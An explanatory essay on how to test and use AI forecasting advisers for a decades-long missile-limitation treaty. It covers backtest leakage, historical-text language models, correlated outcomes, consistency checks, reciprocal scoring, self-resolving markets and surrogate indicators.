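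The near term here is very short. A system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and an early ranking after about ten days. All the questions in the Cup that ended in September had resolved by then.

### What skill over weeks shows about decades

A short-range score barely reflects some errors that would ruin a 30-year forecast. Suppose one adviser estimates that treaties like the cap fail at 2 percent a year, another estimates 4 percent, and the second is right. Over 50 days, the first estimate implies a 0.28 percent chance of failure and the second 0.56 percent. An error in a probability raises the expected Brier score, where higher is worse, by the square of the error, so the first adviser's error raises its score by about 0.000008. Over 30 years, the same two rates imply survival probabilities of 55 and 29 percent, and the error raises the score by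 0.063, about 8,000 times as much. It would take 50-day results from nearly 3,000 independent treaties to show reliably that the first adviser was wrong. An adviser could therefore rank first on short-range forecasts and still be badly wrong about the 30-year survival probability, the number the ministers need most.

Some of what makes AI systems good at forecasting weeks ahead also loses its value over longer periods. Telling the Future describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel plans. News of that kind is almost no help in forecasting 2057. The speed of AI systems should remain an advantage for longer, because it lets them look up a historical base rate for almost every part of a question, where a human forecaster would often have to rely on judgement.

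There is a little evidence on how far ahead people can forecast well. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has shown that this factor of five holds for longer forecasts. If it did, a superforecaster looking 30 years ahead would do as well as a regular forecaster looking six years ahead. In Tetlock's 25-year study, the value of expertise depended on the subject.

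AI systems will answer longer-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch gave a 7 percent chance that colds and similar infections would become half as common in the United States by 2040. It sensibly cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the 50 years of failed vaccine research against them. But nobody can score the forecast until about 2040, and the system warned that the data might be too poor even then.

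AI systems have been weaker at the conditional forecasts that the ministers also need. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts it consulted thought AI still trailed superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement.

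The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilizations, to score both halves of a conditional forecast. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the decision's true effect. If an AI adviser cannot predict what a treaty would do in Freeciv, its forecasts about real treaties deserve little trust. Success in the game would be weaker evidence, because real governments are much harder to predict.

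### Testing on past events

Instead of waiting 30 years for a score, researchers can test the adviser on the past. In a *backtest*, they give a system only what people knew on some earlier date, ask what will happen next, and grade the answers immediately. If information from after that date reaches the system, a problem called *leakage*, the backtest measures memory as well as foresight.

Leakage can easily be mistaken for skill. Suppose a system remembers the outcomes of 40 percent of border questions and, knowing nothing else about borders, gives a 50 percent chance of change on the rest. Its Brier score would be 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15, the same as Tetlock's forecasters achieved on border forecasts 25 years ahead.

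Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this can happen, including one that doesn't require the system to see a forbidden document. For example, a question from 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. Someone setting a backtest in 2025 might include it because her death has settled the answer. But she would have turned 100 in 2026. A system that knows the grading takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 percent of one published set of questions and at least 10 percent of another.

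A backtest about treaties would be especially vulnerable because, at the start of 2027, the only treaties signed after 1997 whose 30-year result is known are those that have already failed. A system could predict failure every time and always be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that the testers could have resolved whatever the answer turned out to be. For 30-year forecasts, that means using only forecasts that start at the beginning of 1997 or earlier.

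Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, a year before Covid-19 appeared in the city. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page is dated correctly, a ranking made later can reveal which pages turned out to matter. A search for articles from 1988 about the INF Treaty might put those that predicted its end at the top.

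These problems affect the evidence for AI forecasting in general. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that nobody had tested claims of parity with superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out leakage or statistical noise. In one of the analyses, a system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with the superforecasters' median of 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65 percent of the search results. If leaks had led to perfect answers on 3 percent of the questions, they would account for the whole difference.

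### Hiding the future from a model that has seen it

Researchers can keep later information out of a forecasting test by replacing the search engine with a fixed archive. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. For each question, the researchers choose a date, and the archive returns only material written on or before that date. They tested nine language models on 216 resolved bets from the prediction market Polymarket. Eight scored better with the archive than without it. The largest relative improvement was a drop in one model's Brier score from 0.234 to 0.179.

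The archive would probably help less on other questions. The researchers chose the 216 questions by using a model to check how strongly earlier posts supported the eventual outcome, and kept only those with strong evidence. Where the archive contained only speculation, reading it made forecasts worse. The main test also set the forecast date just one day before each market closed.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, applied the same idea to news. They used stored monthly collections of articles to train a small forecasting model and to test it on events from May to August 2025. It matched much larger commercial models. They found that leaks also do harm during training. Keeping practice questions that gave away their own answers made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

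A frozen archive limits what a model can look up but not what it learned in training. Both teams avoided this problem by asking about events that happened after their models were trained. That does not work for testing 30-year forecasts, because any model the ministers might consult was trained on accounts of how the Cold War ended.

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works. Some questions were about the state of the world at the cutoff. Others were about consequences, and the model had to reason without using a later event that affected the outcome. The study compared a basic instruction with one that made the model first restate its cutoff date and recall relevant facts from before it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer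 that fitted the cutoff.

| Model | Facts, basic instruction | Facts, with recall | Consequences, basic instruction | Consequences, with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 80% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 74% | 51% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 79% | 62% | 70% |

Forecasting a treaty is much more like answering the questions about consequences, on which the models failed at least 30 percent of the time with this method. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, as forecasting systems normally do, cut its success on those questions from 51 to 25 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts.

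The method did better on a simpler task. Asai and colleagues took 900 historical events from the 13th century onwards, set cutoffs up to nine years before each one, and asked Llama whether the event had ever occurred. With the recall step, it correctly answered no about 90 percent of the time. But a model's knowledge of a war can still affect the probability it gives for a treaty, even if it denies that the war happened. The test shows that the model can act as if it doesn't know about an event, but the ministers need more than that.

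### Models that have read only old text

A more thorough remedy is a *historical-text model*, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If that text ends in 1913, the model has no information about the First World War. One of the largest such models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie's developers trained it on 260 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, from English books, newspapers, patents and other documents published before 1930.

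*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes two other projects that trained language models on text from before a cutoff date. In one, a team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A family like this would suit long-range tests because researchers could put the same question to models with different cutoffs. In the other, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its 54 billion training tokens come almost entirely from digitized library books.

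To keep modern material out of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the scanned text. They also had to teach the model to answer questions, which developers often do with example answers written by a modern AI system. The researchers instead accepted only answers whose words all appeared in the old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

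They then tested the model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measured how surprising the model found a description of each event:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes.

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2^100, the surprise is 1 bit per byte, and at 1 in 2^150 it is 1.5 bits per byte. For the historical-text models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff date and reached a higher level afterwards. For a modern model it stayed roughly flat, as expected, since that model was probably trained on text about all the events.

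In the other test, the researchers asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. TypewriterLM's better version gave the right year and some other correct detail for 6.2 percent of the events before 1913 and 0.1 percent of later ones, or about one event. When the researchers did not require the year, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. By this looser standard, Talkie described 53.3 percent of the events before its own cutoff and 0.9 percent of later ones.

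These rates probably understate the leakage, because the models can describe so little of what they were trained on. If TypewriterLM can describe only a fifth of the events from its own period, then describing 0.6 percent of later events suggests that its training text covered roughly 3 percent of them. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes that the library had dated by the year their series began. Talkie has also correctly named the American president of 1936.

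Neither test measures forecasting. A model that had learned nothing would score high on surprise for every event and forecast none of them. A model that in 1913 gave a general European war a 40 percent chance within ten years would have forecast very well, but its surprise score for the war might be lower than other models' scores, which in this test looks like a leak. Surprise also depends on vocabulary, so descriptions of the internet would score high for a model from 1913 even if it had predicted the growth of communications well.

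*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a scored long-range test. The researchers trained a separate model for every cutoff year from 1999 to 2024 and had each one complete a list of American presidents. The models never named the winner in 73 attempts at elections after their cutoffs, one of which was 25 years ahead. The researchers hoped for this result, because correct answers would have suggested that later information had leaked into the training data. It was an unfair test of foresight, because the models had to give a single name instead of probabilities, and hardly anyone in 1999 could have predicted that Barack Obama would become president.

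No one seems to have published scores for a historical-text model's probability forecasts over decades. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past only as a direction for future work. Astral Codex Ten says the "dream experimental setup" would be to remove an AI system's knowledge of modern events and then ask it to forecast them.

Even if someone ran the experiment, a poor result would be hard to interpret, because the models are weak. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM got 27.9 percent right, where guessing would score about 25. A modern model with about half as many parameters got 51.6 percent. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The models trained on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to authentic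 answers from the period. They could not compete with commercial systems when they had to write their own answers, as a forecaster must.

The ministers would learn more from a good result. A study by He and colleagues tested a model whose training data ended before the events it forecast, and treated its performance as a lower bound on what is predictable. They had the model predict the next day's share prices from news headlines, and measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which is profit relative to risk. It reached 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a modern model, so at least 54 percent of the modern model's success seems to be genuine. The rest could come from leakage or from the modern model's greater ability, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Yakura and colleagues note the same difficulty in their own experiments, since no available model differs from a historical one only in its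 cutoff date.

Researchers could never test the ministers' adviser this way, because its training data already includes the history. At best, they could apply its forecasting procedure to a model trained only on historical text, with the same instructions and way of splitting questions into parts, and see whether the procedure beats a base rate. To avoid choosing questions with hindsight, they could take every treaty in an official register from the 1920s and ask the model how likely each was to still be working 30 years later.

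### One history and few independent cases

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed a similar approach, in which developers would take a model trained on old data, train it to reason well with that data, and then check its forecasts of large-scale events. The main limit, he explained, is that the outcomes used for training can reveal something about the outcomes set aside for the test. If developers place a model in 2002 and train it partly on whether there will be a recession in 2008, the model also learns something about later unemployment and health. This happens because the world economy has only one history, whereas predictions about what will happen to a million different workers next year would be largely independent of one another.

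Shared causes also weaken a test even when no information leaks. Suppose an adviser gives each of 20 past arrangements a 90 percent chance of lasting 30 years, and the testers reject that forecast if 15 or fewer survive. If the arrangements are independent, the adviser would fail this test 4 percent of the time if the true chance is 90 percent, and 76 percent of the time if it is 70 percent. That is close to the usual standard for such tests, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real error, so about 20 independent cases are enough to tell 90 percent from 70.

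Now suppose the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2. If the true survival rate is 70 percent, an arrangement has a 76 percent chance of lasting when another one on the list has lasted, and 56 percent when the other has failed. The number of independent cases that would provide as much information is

effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of arrangements and r is the correlation between any two of them. With 20 arrangements and a correlation of 0.2, that is 20 / 4.8, or about four. With four independent cases, the nearest equivalent test would reject the adviser if two or fewer survived, and it would catch the overconfident one only 35 percent of the time.

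Adding more arrangements from the same period hardly helps.

| Arrangements tested | Effective cases, correlation 0.05 | Effective cases, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true value could be higher. In the earlier example of 20 treaties that all relied on the same assumption about submarines, the correlation is about 0.57, so the 20 treaties would count as fewer than two independent ones. The Second World War probably had a similar effect on treaties from the 1920s. A register might list hundreds, but many would have ended for the same reason within a few years of each other.

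Testing in several separate periods would help more. If arrangements from different periods were independent, five periods with 20 arrangements each would provide about 21 effective cases, just enough for the test above. But only seven 30-year periods fit between 1817 and 2027, and each needs its own model, trained only on text from before it began. There is little text to train on for the earliest periods. The periods are also not fully independent, since the settlement after one war can help cause the next.

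When one event affects the answers to many questions, a system can also score well by gambling on that event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in 2023 answering questions about American politics in 2025. It could assume that one party will win the presidential election and answer everything else to match. Half the time, it would beat a careful forecaster on nearly every question. In a backtest from 1930, a system that treated a second world war as certain would score very well for the same reason. If developers tried ten procedures and reported the best, that procedure might have won only because it made the right bet.

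Shared causes make failures just as hard to interpret. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Some experts count these misses as one error because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that forecasting from base rates works badly in this field. The ministers would like to know which explanation is right, since the cap's chances depend on how fast AI speeds up weapons research, but a few years of closely related outcomes cannot settle the question.

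Until someone runs a test over several periods, the ministers have little reason to move *k* far from 0.3, where *k* is the share of the adviser's difference from the base rate that they keep. Matching superforecasters over 50 days shows that the adviser can weigh evidence, but not that its estimates of yearly risk are right. Forecasts of whether a third state will build the missile are a better place to begin testing than forecasts about the treaty as a whole. Decisions to build a weapon depend partly on each country's own engineers, money and enemies, so their outcomes may be less correlated than those of treaties. With a correlation of 0.05, 20 countries would count as about ten independent cases, which is more than even a thousand treaties would provide with a correlation of 0.2.

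## Checking a forecast before its outcome is known

A test over several historical periods would take years to prepare, and the ministers have to decide on the treaty sooner. They can check now whether the adviser's forecasts contradict each other and compare them with other people's. Once the treaty starts, they can watch early indicators. They can also ask forecasters who disagree to debate each other.

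### Probabilities that have to fit together

An adviser might give the cap a 5 percent chance of failing within 10 years and a 5 percent chance of failing within 30. Any failure in the first 10 years is also a failure within 30, so these figures imply that the risk drops to zero in 2037 and stays there for the last 20 years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the 30-year figure would be 14 percent. A falling risk could justify a figure between 5 and 14 percent.

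Forecasts on different subjects also constrain each other. If A is the cap lasting 30 years and B is a third state building the missile, then

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)).

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of B at 40 percent, and the cap's chance of lasting at 15 percent if B happens and 85 percent if it does not. Those answers imply a 57 percent chance overall, so if the adviser says 70 percent when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. The ministers cannot tell which, but they can ask the adviser to reconcile them. If it settled on 57 percent, the ministers' own adjusted forecast would fall from 49 percent to 45 percent.

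Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated this kind of check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They credit the idea to a 2023 paper by Lukas Fluri and two co-authors, who found that GPT-4 contradicted itself even when asked a question and its opposite. In the newer version, a language model turns each forecasting question into a set of logically related ones. The forecaster answers each separately, and a program tests the answers against ten rules.

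To measure how bad a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the probabilities as betting prices and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee whatever happened. For a question with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, that is

profit = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q)).

An adviser that gives the cap a 70 percent chance of lasting and a 40 percent chance of failing allows a profit of 0.011, just above the 0.01 at which the researchers count a check as failed. Answers of 97 and 13 percent also add up to 110 percent, but the profit is more than three times as large because small errors matter more near certainty.

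The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy. They tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, using questions that all resolved within a few months. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high positive number means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
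|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A question and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional forecasts tracked accuracy well, but some of the others hardly did. Part of the link is that better models do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general exam of college subjects had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined. A second measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, 0.85 and 0.66 for the checks combined.

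Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes seven of the ten. It fails the check in the table's first row because half of a half is a quarter, not a half, which may be one reason that check is more informative. Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting a model's answers until they obeyed a particular rule. The model became more consistent on that rule, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or forecast more accurately. If a developer trains an adviser to pass consistency checks, the ministers will learn little from the result.

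Nobody yet knows whether consistency correlates with accuracy over longer periods. The researchers have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will allow them to compare the two over about four years.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that cannot see each other's work. The organizers then pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median forecast.

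A forecaster's incentive to be accurate comes from what she expects of the other group. If she thinks it will study the question seriously and report what it finds, her best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose when they have to match each other without talking.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another may agree on an answer without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They might all write zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build a careful model and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. The remedy is to include one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent. Then,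 if careful work leads everyone to the same figure, only that figure can win.

The method also gives people a reason to ignore information that only they have. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in a rare language would leave it out of her forecast if she thought the other group had missed it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent.

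In a randomized experiment, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes. Both groups did better than a group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters ranked 13 American policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The experiment needed questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so it did not directly test forecasts over 30 years. In a later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that methods like this would be worth having even if they improved only planning one to five years ahead.

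For the missile cap, the main danger is an error that both groups share. Suppose everyone believes that treaties like this fail at 2 percent a year, so both groups have a median forecast of 55 percent. If the true rate is 4 percent, a forecaster who works this out should say 29 percent, but she would then miss the other group's median by 26 points and lose the prize to people who repeated the mistake. Two groups made up of copies of one AI model would match each other almost perfectly whether or not they were right.

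*Self-resolving prediction markets* use a different stand-in for the truth. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every turn there is a small fixed chance that the market closes, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *m* to *f* earns

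r × ln(f/m) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − m)).

A forecaster who raises the cap's estimated chance from 50 to 60 percent gains 0.06 if the market ends at 70 percent and loses 0.06 if it ends at 40 percent. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

The flat fee protects the market against profitable lies. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose evidence points to 49 percent but who claims 99 percent. If the next forecaster is the last, knows little and believes the claim, the final forecast is also about 99 percent and the liar looks very accurate. If several well-informed people forecast after the liar and before the final forecast, their evidence outweighs the lie. The researchers prove that with enough of these people, each forecaster earns the most by being honest, as long as the others are honest.

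The proof assumes that the forecasters' evidence is independent once the outcome is given. AI advisers that have learned from the same histories violate this assumption badly. Five such advisers might all have absorbed one misleading account of arms control, which on its own would move a reader from 50 to 70 percent. If each adviser treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence and adds its own, the market rises to 84 percent after the second turn and almost 99 percent after the fifth. The formula rewards each adviser for moving the market towards its final value.

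The case for these markets is still theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing them the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes ordinary markets that settle on their own final price as a bubble with no fundamental value. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled that way after the replications ran late, and it had predicted 75 percent of the results correctly. But its traders had expected a real outcome to decide their pay, so its success is not evidence that markets work without one.

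### Early indicators and what they miss

Once the treaty is in force, its early effects begin to provide evidence about whether the forecast is right. Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes too long to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several early measurements into one prediction of the long-run result.

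Their method needs two sets of data. One contains older cases with both the early measurements and the final outcome, and researchers use it to learn how the two are related. The other comes from an experiment that records how a new policy changes the early measurements. In the simplest version, researchers predict the long-run effect by multiplying each early effect by its weight from the older data and adding the results. For example, smaller classes might raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the older data link each mathematics point to an extra 0.5 percentage points of high-school graduation and each reading point to an extra 1, the predicted gain is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 4 percentage points.

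Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results for participants in Riverside and predicted them from employment, earnings and welfare records over the first six quarters. They learned the weights for these predictions from data on three other places. The predicted effects were close to the real effects over nine years, and the estimate of the effect on employment was more precise than one based on the observed long-run outcomes.

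Few other tests have covered such a long period. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used revenue after 18 months as its final outcome. In the technology industry, a short-run effect often means one measured after seven days, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concluded that Netflix would gain more from running many quick experiments than it would lose from their lower reliability. Netflix can tolerate some wrong answers because it runs so many experiments, whereas the two states will sign this treaty only once.

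The method relies on a strong assumption, called *surrogacy*, that the policy affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. This assumption would fail if, for example, smaller classes also taught children patience that raised their later earnings without changing their test scores. The older cases must also resemble the new one, and the policy's effect on the early measurements must be separable from other causes, as in a randomized experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets alone. They could check them in California only because they also had the long-term results that the method is meant to predict.

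A treaty can violate surrogacy even when every indicator looks excellent. Suppose the ministers review the cap after five years and find every inspection complete, both counts below 500, the inspectors fully paid and all disputes settled. If 75 percent of past agreements with such a record lasted 30 years, they might raise their forecast to 75 percent. But T, the value of a year of cheating in the earlier repeated game, may be growing by 3 percent a year because both states have cut their missile defences. Cheating would then become worthwhile in year 27. The reviews in years 5, 15 and 25 would all find a perfect record, but the cap would still fail before 2057.

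Good indicators could even make matters worse if both governments cut their defences faster because inspections were going smoothly. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a policy improves the early indicator but harms the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a business change that makes customers more active at first but reduces their number in the long run.

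The obvious fix is to add T to the list of indicators, but T changes so slowly that its trend would take many years to measure. If each estimate of T could be wrong by 10 percent either way, two estimates five years apart would be consistent with anything from a fall of 1 percent a year to growth of 7 percent a year. After 15 years the range would narrow to growth of between 1.6 and 4.4 percent a year, which puts the breakdown between year 18 and year 49. That range is still wide, but by then it would justify restoring some of the missile defences.

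Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measurements that have predicted long-run results in several studies. Such a library is realistic for job training, where programmes are common and enrol thousands of people. Weapons limits with inspections are far rarer, and historians would have to reconstruct what each state stood to gain by cheating. *Save 2050* proposes using interim indicators and peer prediction to score forecasts that reach 2050, and labelling the scores provisional. Any five-year review of the cap would also be best labelled provisional.

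### When argument changes nobody's mind

If two well-informed advisers disagree about the cap, a long debate may not bring them closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

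The earlier consistency check can do little to settle such a dispute, as the tournament's forecasts of nuclear war show. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists the median forecasts of the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
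| 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% |

The specialists' figures imply a steady risk of about 0.11 or 0.12 percent a year, and the superforecasters' imply roughly half that. Each group's figures are fairly consistent across time periods, but the two groups cannot both be right.

Karger and colleagues find the deadlock puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without bias, since someone may sincerely believe that AI will be safe until it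 passes a certain level of ability and dangerous afterwards.

Scoring the tournament's short-range questions can show who forecasts well over a few years, but some of the answers would provide little evidence for one view of the long run over the other. The superforecasters gave a 99.5 percent chance that no such nuclear war would happen by 2030, and the specialists gave 99 percent. If none happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.005 to 1.

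A debate is more useful if it produces a question that the two sides answer differently and that events will settle early. Suppose the adviser says the cap has a 70 percent chance of lasting, a sceptic says 40 percent, and they trace the disagreement to how quickly a third state could build the missile. The adviser gives a 10 percent chance that some third state will test a suitable engine by 2032, and the sceptic gives 35 percent. If the ministers trust the two equally at first, a test by 2032 should raise their trust in the sceptic's view to 78 percent. If there is no test by then, their trust in the adviser's view should rise to 58 percent.

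### Forecasts of what a policy would change

Experts can also disagree strongly about a danger while largely agreeing about what would reduce it. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Both groups then estimated how much several policies would reduce that risk.

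| Policy | Reduction in risk, experts | Reduction in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each of those states of how it might use nuclear weapons by accident | 20% | 10% |
| All six policies in the study | 50% | 42% |

The proportions are fairly close, but they apply to very different starting risks. The crisis network would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points on the experts' figures and by 0.15 on the superforecasters'. The experts also thought that spending $500 million to promote the network would raise its chance of being set up from 15 to 25 percent, while the superforecasters said from 10 to 18 percent. Multiplying these medians gives only a rough answer, but it suggests the spending would reduce the risk about ten times as much on the experts' figures as on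 the superforecasters'.

The forecasts in the two studies are inconsistent with each other. A war that reduced the world's population by a tenth would kill far more than 10 million people, so it must be the less likely event. But the superforecasters of 2022 gave it a 0.5 percent chance by 2030 and 1.8 percent by 2050, which suggests about 1.4 percent by 2045, while the superforecasters of 2024 gave the smaller catastrophe only 1 percent by 2045. The two groups answered two years apart and may not have included the same people, so perhaps no forecaster contradicted themselves, but a government could not plan on both figures.

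Conditional forecasts can also mislead about the effects of a policy. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths if a government requires masks, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. Conversely, a forecast can make a treaty seem more effective than it is, because states are more likely to sign when they already get on well.

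Suppose the cap would have no effect. Two states on good terms have an 80 percent chance of staying below 500 missiles, and two on bad terms have a 40 percent chance. Good and bad terms are equally likely, and the states sign nine times in ten if relations are good but only one time in ten if they are bad. The correct forecast is then a 76 percent chance of staying below 500 if they sign and 44 percent if they do not. The treaty appears to raise the chance by 32 percentage points even though it has no effect.

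Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same for the moment. The ministers should likewise ask the adviser how likely restraint is if both states sign the treaty tomorrow, and how likely it is if they do not, with relations between them exactly as they are today in both cases.

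## Acting on advice that may not hold for decades

After all these checks, the ministers still forecast only about even odds, and they have to decide on that basis. They can insist on advice in a form that stays useful after the signing, and look for a treaty that does reasonably well even if the forecast is wrong.

### What to require of the adviser

The ministers should have the advice in writing before they sign, because afterwards each government will have reasons to dispute what the adviser meant. For the missile cap, with invented details, the document might contain:

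1. *A dated forecast.* The cap has a 70 percent chance of meeting its three conditions until 1 January 2057, and a 94 percent chance of meeting them until 2032.
2. *The slow variables.* What a state could gain from a year of secret cheating is growing by 1 to 2 percent a year. If that growth passes 2.7 percent, the cap will probably fail before 2057.
3. *The strongest case for failure.* A third state tests a suitable engine in 2031 and deploys the missile in 2037. Neither original state can respond within the cap, so both leave.
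4. *Signs that reopen the decision.* The ministers meet within 60 days if a third state tests such an engine, if an inspection is six months late, or if either state cuts the inspectors' budget by a fifth.

An AI adviser that has just recommended the treaty may make only a weak case that the treaty will fail. One safeguard is to have a different system make that case, and to accept the result only when a human sceptic agrees that it states their objections properly.

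The US Army used a similar exercise, called assumption-based planning, to revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners go through a written plan and mark every assumption that would make the plan fail if it were wrong. They then ask which of these could become wrong during the plan's lifetime, how to make that less likely, and what to do if it happens anyway. The missile states might make a third state less likely to arm by sharing early-warning data with it, and they might agree now on how far the cap would rise if it armed anyway.

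The adviser should say what its forecast would be after seeing each sign. Suppose it thinks an engine test by 2032 is 10 percent likely, and that a test would cut its forecast from 70 percent to 25 percent. To be consistent, it should raise the forecast to 75 percent if no test happens by then. If the adviser lists several bad signs but would be no more confident if none of them appeared, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

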